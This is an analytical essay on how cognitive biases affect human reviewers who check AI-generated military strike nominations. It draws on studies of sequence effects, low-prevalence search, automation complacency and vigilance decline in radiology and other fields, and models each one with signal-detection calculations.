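*Daily Horizons* (Simonsohn and Gino, 2013) looked for this effect in more than 9,000 MBA admissions interviews conducted over ten years. Interviewers scored applicants from 1 to 5. When the average score an interviewer had already given that day was 0.75 points higher, the next applicant's predicted score was about 0.075 points lower. An applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard business-school admission test, to offset that drop. The analysis controlled for characteristics of applicants and interviewers, including test scores, work experience and the rating of the written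 application. These controls make it less likely that the drop occurred because weaker applicants came later in the day, although they cannot capture everything an interviewer sees in person.

Chen and colleagues point out that in Simonsohn and Gino's model, interviewers react to the day's average score regardless of order, whereas under the gambler's fallacy they give extra weight to the latest case. A break in the day should also affect the two patterns differently. If reviewers compare each case with the earlier ones from that day, a new day would reset the comparison but a coffee break would not. If they compare cases only within a batch, the way an officer divides a list into folders could change the verdicts.

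A medical study illustrates what might happen when reviewers work in a chain. In 1934 the American Child Health Association had doctors examine 389 children to see whether they needed their tonsils removed. The children whom one doctor cleared went on to another. As Leibovitch recounts, three doctors in succession each found that about half of the children sent to them needed the operation. The later doctors apparently looked for the usual share of sick children, even though a colleague had already removed the children he judged sick from the group.

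If senior officers or lawyers behave this way when they check nominations that an analyst has approved, they will send back a similar share whether the analyst was careful or careless. A steady rejection rate is therefore poor evidence that this second check catches errors. Narrow bracketing is most dangerous when a batch is unusual. If an outdated map has invalidated all ten nominations in a folder, a reviewer who expects one or two bad ones may stop looking after finding that many.

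Committees do not necessarily cancel out such errors. In *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*, Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2021) studied panels that chose which internal research and development projects to fund at a large professional services firm. The panels saw proposals in random order, and a proposal was less likely to be funded if it followed one that had been. Each award leaves less of a panel's budget, but, like a quota, that would not explain a special effect of the immediately preceding project. The study weakens the assumption that adding a commander and a lawyer to a military review will remove an order effect, at least if everyone sees the nominations in the same order.

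### When judgments follow the previous case

A judgment can also be pulled toward the one before it. This is called assimilation, the opposite of contrast, and vision researchers call a common form of it serial dependence. *Serial dependence in visual perception* (Fischer and Whitney, 2014) found that people asked to report the tilt of a striped patch erred toward the tilt of patches they had seen seconds earlier. The usual explanation is that the world changes little from one moment to the next, so blending a blurry view with the last one normally makes vision more reliable. This blending introduces errors when the images in a queue are unrelated.

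Training does not seem to remove this bias. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) placed simulated lesions on real X-ray images and asked radiologists to identify their shapes. On average, the shape a radiologist reported shifted 13% of the way toward the lesion in the preceding image, and the image before that also had some effect. Untrained people showed similar results. Recognising artificial shapes is much simpler than making a diagnosis, so the 13% does not measure how often radiologists miss a cancer because of the previous patient.

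The closest military counterpart is an analyst checking the boxes that software draws on drone and satellite imagery. A blurred vehicle could look more like a missile launcher if the analyst has just seen a clear image of one. That would make a false approval more likely, whereas a contrast effect would make the same vehicle look less like a launcher.

Judges' sentences can also assimilate toward earlier ones. In *Judicial Scarring*, a 2023 draft, Srinivasan examined 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois. In the ten days after sentencing someone for first-degree murder, a judge gave other defendants sentences 97 days longer than expected, an increase of 13% on the mean. Srinivasan used other judges in the same courthouse who had not just sentenced a murderer as the benchmark. The increase was 186 days larger for defendants of the murderer's race than for others, and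 the main effect faded over about 40 days.

This is the reverse of what Pepitone and DiNubile found in the laboratory, and it is hard to reconcile with Leibovitch's results. Srinivasan considers several explanations, including anchoring (the murderer's long sentence became a starting point for the next one), anger, and a temporary belief that violent crime is more common. Judges may also have postponed some of their harder cases until after the murder case. The share of serious felonies rose slightly in those ten days. The analysis controlled for the class of felony, but cases within a class could have been worse in ways the data do not record. Srinivasan's and Leibovitch's studies also measure different things. Leibovitch followed new judges through months of ordinary cases, while Srinivasan looked at mostly experienced judges after a single extreme one.

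Rodríguez and Blanco suggest that people contrast cases when they judge each one separately, and anchor on the first information when they combine several pieces into one judgment. By that rule, a queue of nominations should produce contrast, while the documents within one nomination's file should produce anchoring. But in studies of faces, participants who rate every face tend to rate one higher after an attractive face. According to Scientific American, this effect comes partly from repeating the last response. In a 2021 British study described by Medical Xpress (2024), people looked at the previous face without rating it, and contrast appeared. Yet the Spanish students sentenced all five crimes and still showed contrast, so giving a verdict on the earlier case cannot determine whether the next judgment shifts toward it or away from it.

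Another proposal is that an abstract, overall impression leads to assimilation, while attention to concrete detail leads to contrast. *Assimilation Effects in Financial Markets*, which studies how investors value mergers, draws on work suggesting this. It would fit a reviewer who glances at a nomination and judges it to be like the last one, but it is hard to test from outside because nobody records how abstractly a person was thinking.

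As a cautious generalisation, assimilation is probably more likely when a person must recognise something unclear within seconds, and contrast when a person must judge how strong or serious a clearly different case is. Srinivasan's judges do not fit this pattern. Similarity between cases does not predict whether assimilation or contrast will occur, since it strengthened both the alternation among asylum judges and the assimilation in Cook County.

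### The same nomination in two places

Suppose software nominates a man because his phone has often been near a suspected weapons store. He might be a fighter or just live next door. As in the earlier examples, the reviewer has d′ = 1.5, treats the two errors as equally bad, and expects 10% of nominations to be invalid. The reviewer therefore rejects when x exceeds 2.21. On its own, the man's file gives an x of 2.20, so the reviewer would narrowly approve the strike.

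In this example, the reviewer sees this file after one of two others. The first, with an x of −1, concerns a commander identified by several independent sources, and the reviewer approves it. The second, with an x of 3.5, is a weak lead, and the reviewer rejects it. For assimilation, the assumed effect is the 13% pull found in radiologists, and for contrast, it is an equal push in the opposite direction. For the gambler's fallacy, the effect is calculated from the imagined urn of 20 nominations, two of them invalid. These sizes are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in targeting.

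| Influence on the reviewer | After the commander | After the weak lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | x = 2.20, criterion 2.21: approve | x = 2.20, criterion 2.21: approve |
| Contrast | x = 2.62, criterion 2.21: reject | x = 2.03, criterion 2.21: approve |
| Gambler's fallacy | x = 2.20, criterion 2.18: reject | x = 2.20, criterion 2.68: approve |
| Assimilation | x = 1.78, criterion 2.21: approve | x = 2.37, criterion 2.21: reject |

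Contrast effects and the gambler's fallacy would both make a reviewer more likely to reject the man's nomination if his file follows the commander's, and to approve it if his file follows the weak lead. Assimilation would have the opposite effect. Under narrow bracketing, the decision would depend on how many nominations the reviewer had already approved that day. A reviewer who had approved unusually many would lean toward rejecting this one, whichever file came just before it.

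To tell contrast from the fallacy, someone could ask reviewers, before they open the next file, how likely the nomination is to be invalid. A changed answer after the commander's case would point to the fallacy, while an unchanged answer followed by a changed verdict would point to contrast. Opposing effects could also cancel out in a log that mixes different kinds of nomination, if an analyst assimilates when identifying vehicles but contrasts when weighing intelligence about people. The log would then show no link between consecutive verdicts on average, even though the order had changed many of them.

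### Does a fixed legal test help?

The legal test is whether the person or site is a lawful target, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Because this test is fixed, how a nomination compares with the previous one should, in principle, not affect the result.

Chen and colleagues similarly argue that the strike zone gives umpires less reason to compare one pitch with another. But umpires still alternated on close pitches, and they were slightly more likely to reverse themselves after an obvious strike, which is consistent with a contrast effect. Earnings news even has an exact measure, the number of cents by which a firm beat its forecast. Investors still have to judge what that number implies about the firm's future, and Hartzmark and Shue think contrast affects this judgment. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines did not prevent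 contrast effects either.

A fixed test probably helps to the extent that it replaces an impression with a question of fact. Whether a building is on the no-strike list doesn't depend on whether the previous target was a commander or a weak lead. But the previous case can affect a reviewer's judgment of whether the intelligence is good enough to identify a man as a fighter, or whether the expected civilian harm is "excessive". A reviewer who has just approved a strike expected to kill thirty bystanders may see five as a small number in the next case, even though the second strike might offer far less military advantage.

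Some comparison is useful. In experiments by Sunstein and colleagues on damage awards, which Leibovitch reviews, people distinguished better between cases when they saw several in quick succession. A commander with too few aircraft also has to compare targets to rank them. Comparison becomes a problem when the same person ranks targets and judges their lawfulness in one pass, because a man can be the best target on a poor list without being a lawful one. Separating the two decisions would at least keep comparisons of military value from influencing the judgment of who the man is.

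Leibovitch proposes showing judges the range of sentences that other courts have given for the same offence, so that they compare a case with more than their own caseload. Leibovitch used Pennsylvania data to show that this is feasible, but did not test whether it changes what judges do. The equivalent for targeting might be to show every reviewer the same set of past files with known outcomes. Showing how often other units had approved similar nominations would be riskier, because if those units had approved nearly everything after a glance, reviewers would learn to do the same.

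## Approving more readily when most nominations are correct

A reviewer may also drift toward approval because most nominations are sound, even without fatigue or any particular order of cases. People looking for something rare tend to miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. People supervising a reliable machine also tend to check it less, which is called automation complacency. Prevalence-induced concept change works in the opposite direction. As bad cases become rare, people start to count milder ones as bad, and so reject more.

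### The best criterion when errors are rare

Part of any drift toward approval may be sensible. For a reviewer with d′ = 1.5 who treats both errors as equally costly, the best criterion is 0.75 when half the nominations are invalid and 2.21 when 10% are. At an error rate of 2%, β = 0.98/0.02 = 49, and

x* = 0.75 + ln(49)/1.5 ≈ 3.34.

This reviewer catches only about 3% of the invalid nominations. The table gives results for queues of 1,000 nominations when the reviewer always uses the criterion that minimises expected cost.

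| Invalid nominations in 1,000 | Cost of a false approval relative to a wrongful rejection | Criterion | Invalid, caught | Invalid, approved | Valid, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.75 | 387 | 113 | 113 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.67 | 86 | 114 | 38 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.21 | 24 | 76 | 12 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.34 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.75 | 77 | 23 | 204 |
| 20 | 9 | 1.88 | 7 | 13 | 29 |

If false approvals and false rejections are treated as equally bad, better software can leave the number of false approvals unchanged. When the number of invalid nominations falls from 500 to 200, the reviewer approves so much more readily that about as many get through as before. With 20 invalid nominations, false approvals are much rarer, but the reviewer catches only one of the 20, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the software.

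If the two errors are equally bad, this leniency is correct. In the 10% queue, the lenient reviewer makes 88 mistakes, while one who kept the criterion at 0.75 would make 227. Approving everything unread would produce 100 mistakes, so lenient review reduces the total by only 12.

If a false approval counts nine times as much as a wrongful rejection, β in the 10% queue is (0.9 × 1)/(0.1 × 9) = 1, the best criterion returns to 0.75, and the reviewer catches 77% of the invalid nominations. With this weighting, the lenient reviewer's mistakes are equivalent to 698 wrongful rejections and the stricter reviewer's to 408.

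Treating a wrongful approval and a wrongful rejection as equally bad is hard to defend when the decision is whether to kill someone. A wrongful killing is permanent, while a valid target that is rejected can often be nominated again with better evidence. There are exceptions, such as a missile launcher about to fire. But for most nominations, a reviewer who minimises the number of mistakes will approve too many. Treating a wrongful approval as nine times as bad as a wrongful rejection is only an illustration, chosen because it exactly offsets a 10% error rate among nominations. At a 2% error rate, the ratio would have to be 49.

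The stricter reviewer might look incompetent to a commander. They reject 281 nominations when only 100 are invalid, and nearly three-quarters of those rejections are mistaken. The lenient reviewer rejects 36, and two-thirds of those rejections are correct. A unit that judged reviewers by how often their rejections were correct would therefore favour the lenient reviewer, who approves 76 of the 100 invalid nominations.

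### Missing what is rare

In research on the low-prevalence effect, "target" means whatever people are looking for, such as a tumour or a gun in a suitcase. For a reviewer of machine nominations, the equivalent is an invalid nomination.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made the effect widely known in 2005. When they cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In 2007, Wolfe's group had people search simulated baggage X-rays for guns and knives, and misses again rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) report in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that this happened mainly because people changed their criterion and wanted more evidence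 before calling something a weapon.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* (Hopkin) reports that Wolfe's group gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags, with banned objects common only in the fourth, and that the screeners were better at spotting the objects in that set. In another study, radiologists at a Boston hospital read 100 mammogram cases, half of them cancers. They missed 30% of the cancers when they read the cases during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when they read them all in one sitting (WBUR, 2011). They may have been more careful in the sitting because they knew it was a test. Even so, this study is probably the closest parallel to an expert reviewing real nominations, because it compares the same cases in both settings.

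*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives the best overall estimate, from a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons in 29 publications. It compared searches in which 1–30% of trials had a target with searches in which about half did. When targets were rare, the criterion for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations stricter, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Novices and professionals did not reliably differ. The true effect may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

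Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2–5% of trials, and the shift grew with the gap between the low and high target rates. If 10% of nominations are invalid, as officers reportedly said of Lavender's, the effect should be weaker than in a queue with 2% errors. But each kind of error may be much rarer than errors as a whole. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. A reviewer might be alert to mistaken names, which turn up every day, but miss the rarer case of a fighter who has just given his phone to a cousin.

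Some reviewers may see their task as confirming that a military target is present rather than finding mistakes, but this would not protect them from approving wrong nominations. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes an abstract about a simulated baggage search in which 98% of bags contained a target. At that rate, people raised more false alarms, although they did not answer "present" any faster. A reviewer who expects a fighter in almost every file could likewise see one where there is none.

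### Slips, unread evidence and wandering minds

The two-curve model assumes that the reviewer has taken in the evidence and only has to decide whether it is strong enough. In a visual search, people also have to decide when to stop looking. Wolfe and others describe a second threshold for this decision, the quitting threshold, which drops when targets are rare. For a reviewer, a lower quitting threshold might mean approving a nomination after reading the summary but not the intercepts behind it.

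In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff found that people who missed a rare target often knew it was there but had already pressed the wrong button. When participants could correct their last response, they caught many of these mistakes. A short delay between approving a strike and releasing the order, with a way to withdraw the approval, might therefore save some people with little extra effort.

It would not help with evidence the reviewer never looked at. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked people's eyes as they searched for either of two letters, each present in 10% of displays. Without any remedy, people missed 32% of the letters, and in more than half of those misses they had never looked directly at the letter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed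 most misses to inattention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

If inattention is the main cause, the calculation of the best criterion describes reviewers' behavior poorly. A reviewer who approves three nominations in ten without paying attention to them, and judges the rest at a criterion of 0.75, would catch 54% of the invalid nominations instead of 77% and reject 16% of the valid ones instead of 23%. In a log, this would look partly like a more lenient criterion and partly like lower sensitivity. Telling such a reviewer how serious a false approval is would help only if it kept them attentive to the file.

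### Checking a reliable system less

Unlike the low-prevalence effect, which occurs even when no machine is involved, automation complacency concerns how closely people watch a machine. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh described the classic experiments in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a simplified flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They had to catch any malfunction that the system missed. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied in reliability.

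In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they caught the failures easily. Complacency seems to be a way of dividing limited attention, so a reviewer who is also answering messages and tracking aircraft is at more risk than one who only reviews. But a nomination is harder to check than a gauge, because the file may contain no sign that anything is wrong.

People also rely on an AI far more after a run of successes than after a run of failures, as in Herold and colleagues' experiment. This is reasonable, but it becomes complacency when they check less than the AI's record justifies, given the harm a mistake could cause. The army targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" may have become complacent, but nobody can be sure without knowing how many of those nominations were invalid.

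Less checking lowers d′, and a stricter criterion can compensate only by rejecting many valid nominations. Suppose a reviewer who only glances at the summary has a d′ of 0.5. In the 10% queue, if both kinds of error count equally, this reviewer's best policy is to approve practically everything. If a false approval counts nine times as much as a false rejection, the best criterion is 0.25, which catches 60% of the invalid nominations but also rejects 40% of the valid ones. A commander would be unlikely to tolerate that for long, and would then have to choose between giving the reviewer more time and accepting more wrongful killings.

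Complacency can also make the software seem more reliable than it is, because a reviewer who checks less finds fewer errors. Imagine a reviewer with d′ = 1.5 who weighs both kinds of error equally and treats the share of nominations they reject as the queue's error rate. They start out expecting the true rate of 10%, catch 24 of the 100 invalid nominations in the first thousand, and reject 3.6% of the queue. Now expecting 3.6%, they catch 7 of the 100 invalid nominations in the second thousand and reject 0.9%. In the third thousand, they catch about one. By then they are approving almost everything, although the true error rate and their ability to tell valid nominations from invalid ones haven't changed.

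### Counting milder cases as bad

It is doubtful that people spiral in this way, because in some experiments they do the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For half the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

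In another of the team's experiments, which resembles the review of nominations, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for scientific studies. The proposals ranged from harmless (listing cities one would like to visit) through ambiguous (giving people a plant that is said to relieve itching but causes it) to clearly unethical. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell in steps from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students were more likely to reject the ambiguous proposals than they had been at the start. Students for whom the share stayed at a third showed no such change.

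With the dots, the effect persisted even when the researchers told students that blue would become rarer, and when they asked students to stay consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students seems to have weakened the effect but did not remove it. The researchers did not test these remedies on the ethics proposals.

This predicts that a reviewer would reject more nominations as the share of correct ones rises, because gaps in the intelligence that once seemed normal would start to look like serious faults. Since wrongly killing someone is worse than wrongly rejecting a target, the extra rejections might be a welcome correction, even if they frustrated a commander who had bought better software.

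The effect also works in reverse. When the researchers made blue dots more common, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. If a military lowers the score needed for a nomination, more of the queue will be invalid, and reviewers might become more tolerant of doubtful files just when they need to be stricter. The same could happen late in a campaign, after the well-documented targets are gone. In another of Levari and colleagues' experiments, participants began to see neutral computer-generated faces as threatening when threatening ones became rare. Similarly, a reviewer who now rarely sees a real commander could start to treat the commander's driver as an important target.

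### Whether reviewers find out when they are wrong

The low-prevalence effect and concept change predict opposite results for a queue with few errors. Lyu and colleagues, including Levari and Wolfe, showed that feedback can determine which of them occurs. They repeated the dot experiment, but in one condition told people after every answer whether it was right. When blue dots became rare, people who got this feedback called fewer ambiguous dots blue, as in the low-prevalence effect, while people who didn't get it called more of them blue, as in concept change. The results were the same with rounded and bumpy shapes.

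Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only how often they say yes. When they rarely do, they suspect they are being too strict and start saying yes more often. People with feedback also learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they say yes less often. Unlike both groups, the reviewer in the spiral assumes that their own verdicts are accurate and concludes that the nominations are reliable.

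In more realistic tasks, withholding feedback often weakens the low-prevalence effect without producing a clear shift the other way. According to Caruso and colleagues, this happened when people looked for road hazards and when experts and novices identified cancerous blood cells. When people matched unfamiliar faces, they missed more of the rare mismatches only if they received feedback. In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people looked for a letter T among Ls. When Ts were rare, people missed more of them with feedback, but without feedback they raised more false alarms and missed no more Ts. If Cox's result carries over to nominations, reviewers without feedback would reject more valid targets when fewer nominations are wrong, but would not get worse at catching errors.

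Feedback greatly increases the shift in the criterion but does not seem to be necessary for it. In the meta-analysis, feedback after every trial added about one standard deviation to the shift, which averaged 1.8, so studies without such feedback probably still found a substantial shift. The Boston radiologists missed more cancers in clinical work even though radiologists cannot learn on the spot whether they read a mammogram correctly.

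Strike reviewers rarely get the kind of feedback that participants in Wolfe's early experiments received. Establishing who died in a building can take weeks, if it happens at all. In this respect reviewers are more like the participants in Levari's experiments, which is a reason not to assume that a high approval rate will keep rising.

Reviewers may have other sources of information, though. Officers using Lavender reportedly knew the 10% error rate, and one of the main things feedback teaches is that errors are rare. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes, in connection with searches for explosives, that being told a rate may not have the same effect as experiencing it. Training could also matter. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, people who had first worked with feedback kept their strict standard for calling something a target after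 the feedback stopped. Reviewers who trained on a mostly valid set, with the answers supplied, could likewise keep approving readily when they moved to the real queue.

The feedback that does reach a reviewer is likely to be one-sided. A commander may complain the same afternoon about a target that got away, while a false approval may never be discovered. If so, reviewers would hear mostly about wrongful rejections and would have good reason, from their point of view, to approve more.

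### Remedies and how long they last

Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several: showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, presenting the display in two halves, and making people wait before they answered. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. Having two people search has produced mixed results.

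Another approach was to ask people which item looked most like the target instead of whether a target was present. This removed the effect, but people then picked out a suspect in every display, whether or not it contained a target. When a later study added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. Requiring reviewers to name the weakest point in each file would probably make them look harder, but it might not change how they vote.

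The best-supported remedy is a burst of cases in which targets are common, with feedback after each answer. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, it was the only one of seven measures Wolfe's group tried in 2007 that increased detection of rare targets. It also increased false alarms, which is a serious drawback in airport screening. In lethal decisions, where a false alarm means wrongly rejecting a nomination, some extra false alarms may be appropriate given the harm a wrongful approval can do.

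Becker and colleagues repeated the test with 102 students. The main task was 250 searches, and 10% of the displays contained a target. In the middle of the task, some students did 50 extra searches with targets in half the displays, followed by feedback. Others had 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all containing a target. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary searches, and false alarms stayed very low.

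When the students had to look for two letters and the extra displays contained only one of them, they got better at detecting that letter but not the other. This suggests that practice at catching mistaken identities may not help a targeting unit catch errors caused by outdated maps. Someone would have to keep updating the practice cases to match the errors now entering the queue, including errors that nobody has discovered yet.

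The extra displays in the eye-tracking experiment also improved detection only modestly, from 68% to about 76%. There was one extra display for every three ordinary ones, so at the same ratio a unit with 1,000 real nominations would need more than 300 made-up ones. Airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its title that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

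It is also unclear whether the effect of a burst lasts long enough to be useful. The airport screeners stayed more alert in the one set of bags that followed the set full of banned objects. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the students did only about 125 ordinary searches after the burst, at roughly three seconds each, so they finished within ten minutes. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also reports effects of prevalence and feedback that persist from one block of images to the next. The effect of a burst of practice at the start of a shift might wear off by the first break. Mammogram readers recall women for further tests at a falling rate during a session, which also suggests that a criterion can shift within hours. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain this fall with a model developed for rare targets.

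Changing what people believe about their own mistakes can work too. In a mammogram task described by Caruso and colleagues, the experimenters exaggerated how many cancers people had missed, and people became too ready to report cancer. A military could do this to its reviewers, but it would be lying to them, and they might stop believing its honest warnings once they found out. Truthful reports of past false approvals would be safer, though there would be few to report if such errors are rare.

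Rewards seem to help only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones, but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. Reviewers who are told that a false approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful rejection may therefore still fall well short of the criterion that this ratio implies.

Alternatively, the reviewer could estimate how likely a nomination is to be invalid and leave the threshold for rejection to the commander, who would set it with legal advice. If a false approval is considered nine times as bad as a false rejection, that threshold is 10%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations* (2026) examines a similar design for people who label rare events, combining probability estimates with a later statistical correction and control over how many positive cases appear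 in the feedback. To make such a correction, a targeting unit would need past nominations with known outcomes. The method would not help if the reviewer had not read the file, but it would force someone to decide openly how much doubt is acceptable.

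## Accuracy and caution over a long reviewing session

An hour or two at the screen can also shift a reviewer's criterion, even when the mix of nominations stays the same. Psychologists have studied long watches since the Second World War, and most of their experiments led them to expect more missed signals over time. But in the largest study of experts doing their ordinary work, mammogram readers raised fewer false alarms as a session went on, with no clear rise in missed cancers. This is less reassuring for targeting. Fewer false alarms spare healthy women unnecessary tests, but a reviewer who likewise raised fewer objections to nominations would approve more strikes.

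### Radar watches and the clock test

In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025) describes how Mackworth imitated the sweep of a radar screen with a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps. Observers had to report when the pointer occasionally made a double jump. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

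The longer people monitor for rare signals, the less likely they are to detect them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's results led to a recommendation that such watches last no more than 30 minutes, and similar limits still apply in jobs such as baggage screening. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that a half-hour rest, a telephone call or information about their performance could restore the observers' detection rate. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so reminding reviewers that lives depend on their alertness may do little.

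Explanations for the decline in detection fall into two groups. Overload theories hold that telling signals from non-signals is hard work and drains a limited mental resource faster than it recovers. Underload theories hold that monotony bores people and their minds wander. Both have some experimental support. Detection has declined faster in more demanding tasks, but it has also improved when researchers made a task more varied or engaging. The remedy would be rest if the cause is overload and more interesting work if it is underload.

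Researchers have also disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity falls or the criterion rises. Klein and Feltmate report that one pair of researchers found a stricter criterion that year and another found lower sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found a loss of sensitivity in most conditions. But Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that many such experiments are flawed because people hardly ever raise a false alarm in them. Someone who becomes more reluctant to report a signal should produce fewer detections and fewer false alarms. If false alarms are near zero from the start, only detections can fall, and the result looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

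Mammography avoids this problem because readers recall about four healthy women for every woman with cancer. Researchers can therefore see whether false alarms and detections change together.

### Reading the list in reverse

In the English breast screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually working through a batch in the same order. If both became less alert toward the end, the last women in the batch would get two inattentive readers. To address this, the CO-OPS trial tested having one of the readers start from the other end.

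*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) analysed 37,688 batches from 46 screening centres, with a median of 35 women per batch. Software chose the reading order at random. In half the batches the two readers worked in opposite directions, and in the rest both worked forwards or both backwards, so readers could not tell which group a batch was in from being given it backwards.

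Across 1,194,147 women, reversing the order made no detectable difference. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite directions and 0.87% when they worked in the same one. Recall and disagreement rates were also about equal. Many second readers could look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid it.

Yet individual readers wanted to recall fewer women as they went through a batch. The average reader's rate fell from 6.4% at the first position to 4.6% at the fortieth, while the cancer detection rate stayed flat. In four years of records from a single centre, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues had already found that recall fell after the first ten cases following a break (*Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, 2012).

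This drift did not affect the trial's overall results. The researchers suggest that readers at the start of a batch do not all recall the same extra women, so the totals change little whether or not the readers' cautious periods coincide. The order could still matter to individual women. When both readers work forwards, women at the top of the list get two cautious readers and those at the bottom get two lenient ones. Having two reviewers take a list of nominations in opposite orders would spread their caution more evenly, even if the unit made just as many mistakes.

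### A million mammograms

English readers often went straight from one batch of 35 to the next. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's time stamps to reconstruct these longer sessions. They counted a gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions as a break and followed readers for up to 200 cases after a break. The analysis covered 1,069,566 women and 360 readers, and the researchers used three years of follow-up to count cancers that screening had missed.

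| Position in the session | Recall rate | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 20th case | – | 64.4 seconds |
| 40th case | 3.99% | – |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

In a programme that screens two million women a year, the fall from the first recall rate to the last amounts to 28,400 fewer recalls a year. Half of the gain in speed came within the first 20 cases, and nearly half of the fall in recall came within the first 40. That is early for exhaustion, so the readers seem to have been settling into the task as much as tiring.

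Neither the number of cancers found per thousand women nor the share of cancers caught changed significantly. Across the four stages of the session for which both were calculated, the criterion for recalling a woman rose without a corresponding change in d′. The readers' overall accuracy improved because the great majority of women are healthy, so a reader who recalls fewer women makes fewer mistakes.

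Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain this with a model that others have used for the low-prevalence effect, in which people also stop searching sooner. The model would account for the falling time per case. Shorter searches might reduce an expert's accuracy only slightly, because experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that a mammogram is abnormal and may then look at the most important areas first.

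In the trial, recall and time per case fell as a batch went on, whether readers worked through the list forwards or backwards. Lower risk among the women later in the list would not explain this, because readers working backwards would have seen those women first and recalled more women as the batch went on.

Readers who chose long sessions might also have been faster and less inclined to recall women already, and their decisions would make up a larger share of those at late positions. The researchers repeated the analysis using only sessions above a given length, for a range of lengths, and found the same decline each time.

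These checks do not remove every effect of letting readers choose when to stop. A reader who felt tired after 60 cases could take a break, so data on 150th cases come only from sessions in which the reader felt able to continue. The study is good evidence about people who can stop when they like, but much weaker evidence about someone whose commander has ordered them to finish the list.

Short breaks restored only part of the initial caution. After at least eight hours away, readers began by recalling about 5% of women. When the researchers also counted sessions that followed breaks as short as 20 minutes, the starting rate was 4.7%. This average includes the overnight breaks, so the rate after short breaks alone must have been lower. In a separate comparison of break lengths, readers also had a higher criterion for recall after less than an hour away than after more than 12 hours.

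### The Norwegian results

A Norwegian study gives more reason for concern. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.9 million mammogram readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women. Between the 10th and the 200th case after a break of at least 15 minutes, the share of readings that wrongly flagged a healthy woman fell from 5.4% to 3.9%. But correct detections also fell, from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, and the share of known cancers that a radiologist caught fell from 88.6% to 84.8%.

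In the two-curve model, these figures correspond to a d′ of 2.83 at the 10th case and 2.80 at the 200th, while the criterion rises from 1.63 to 1.77. The higher criterion alone would have reduced the share of cancers caught to about 85.5%. Most of the Norwegian decline therefore looks like growing reluctance to flag a case rather than a loss of ability.

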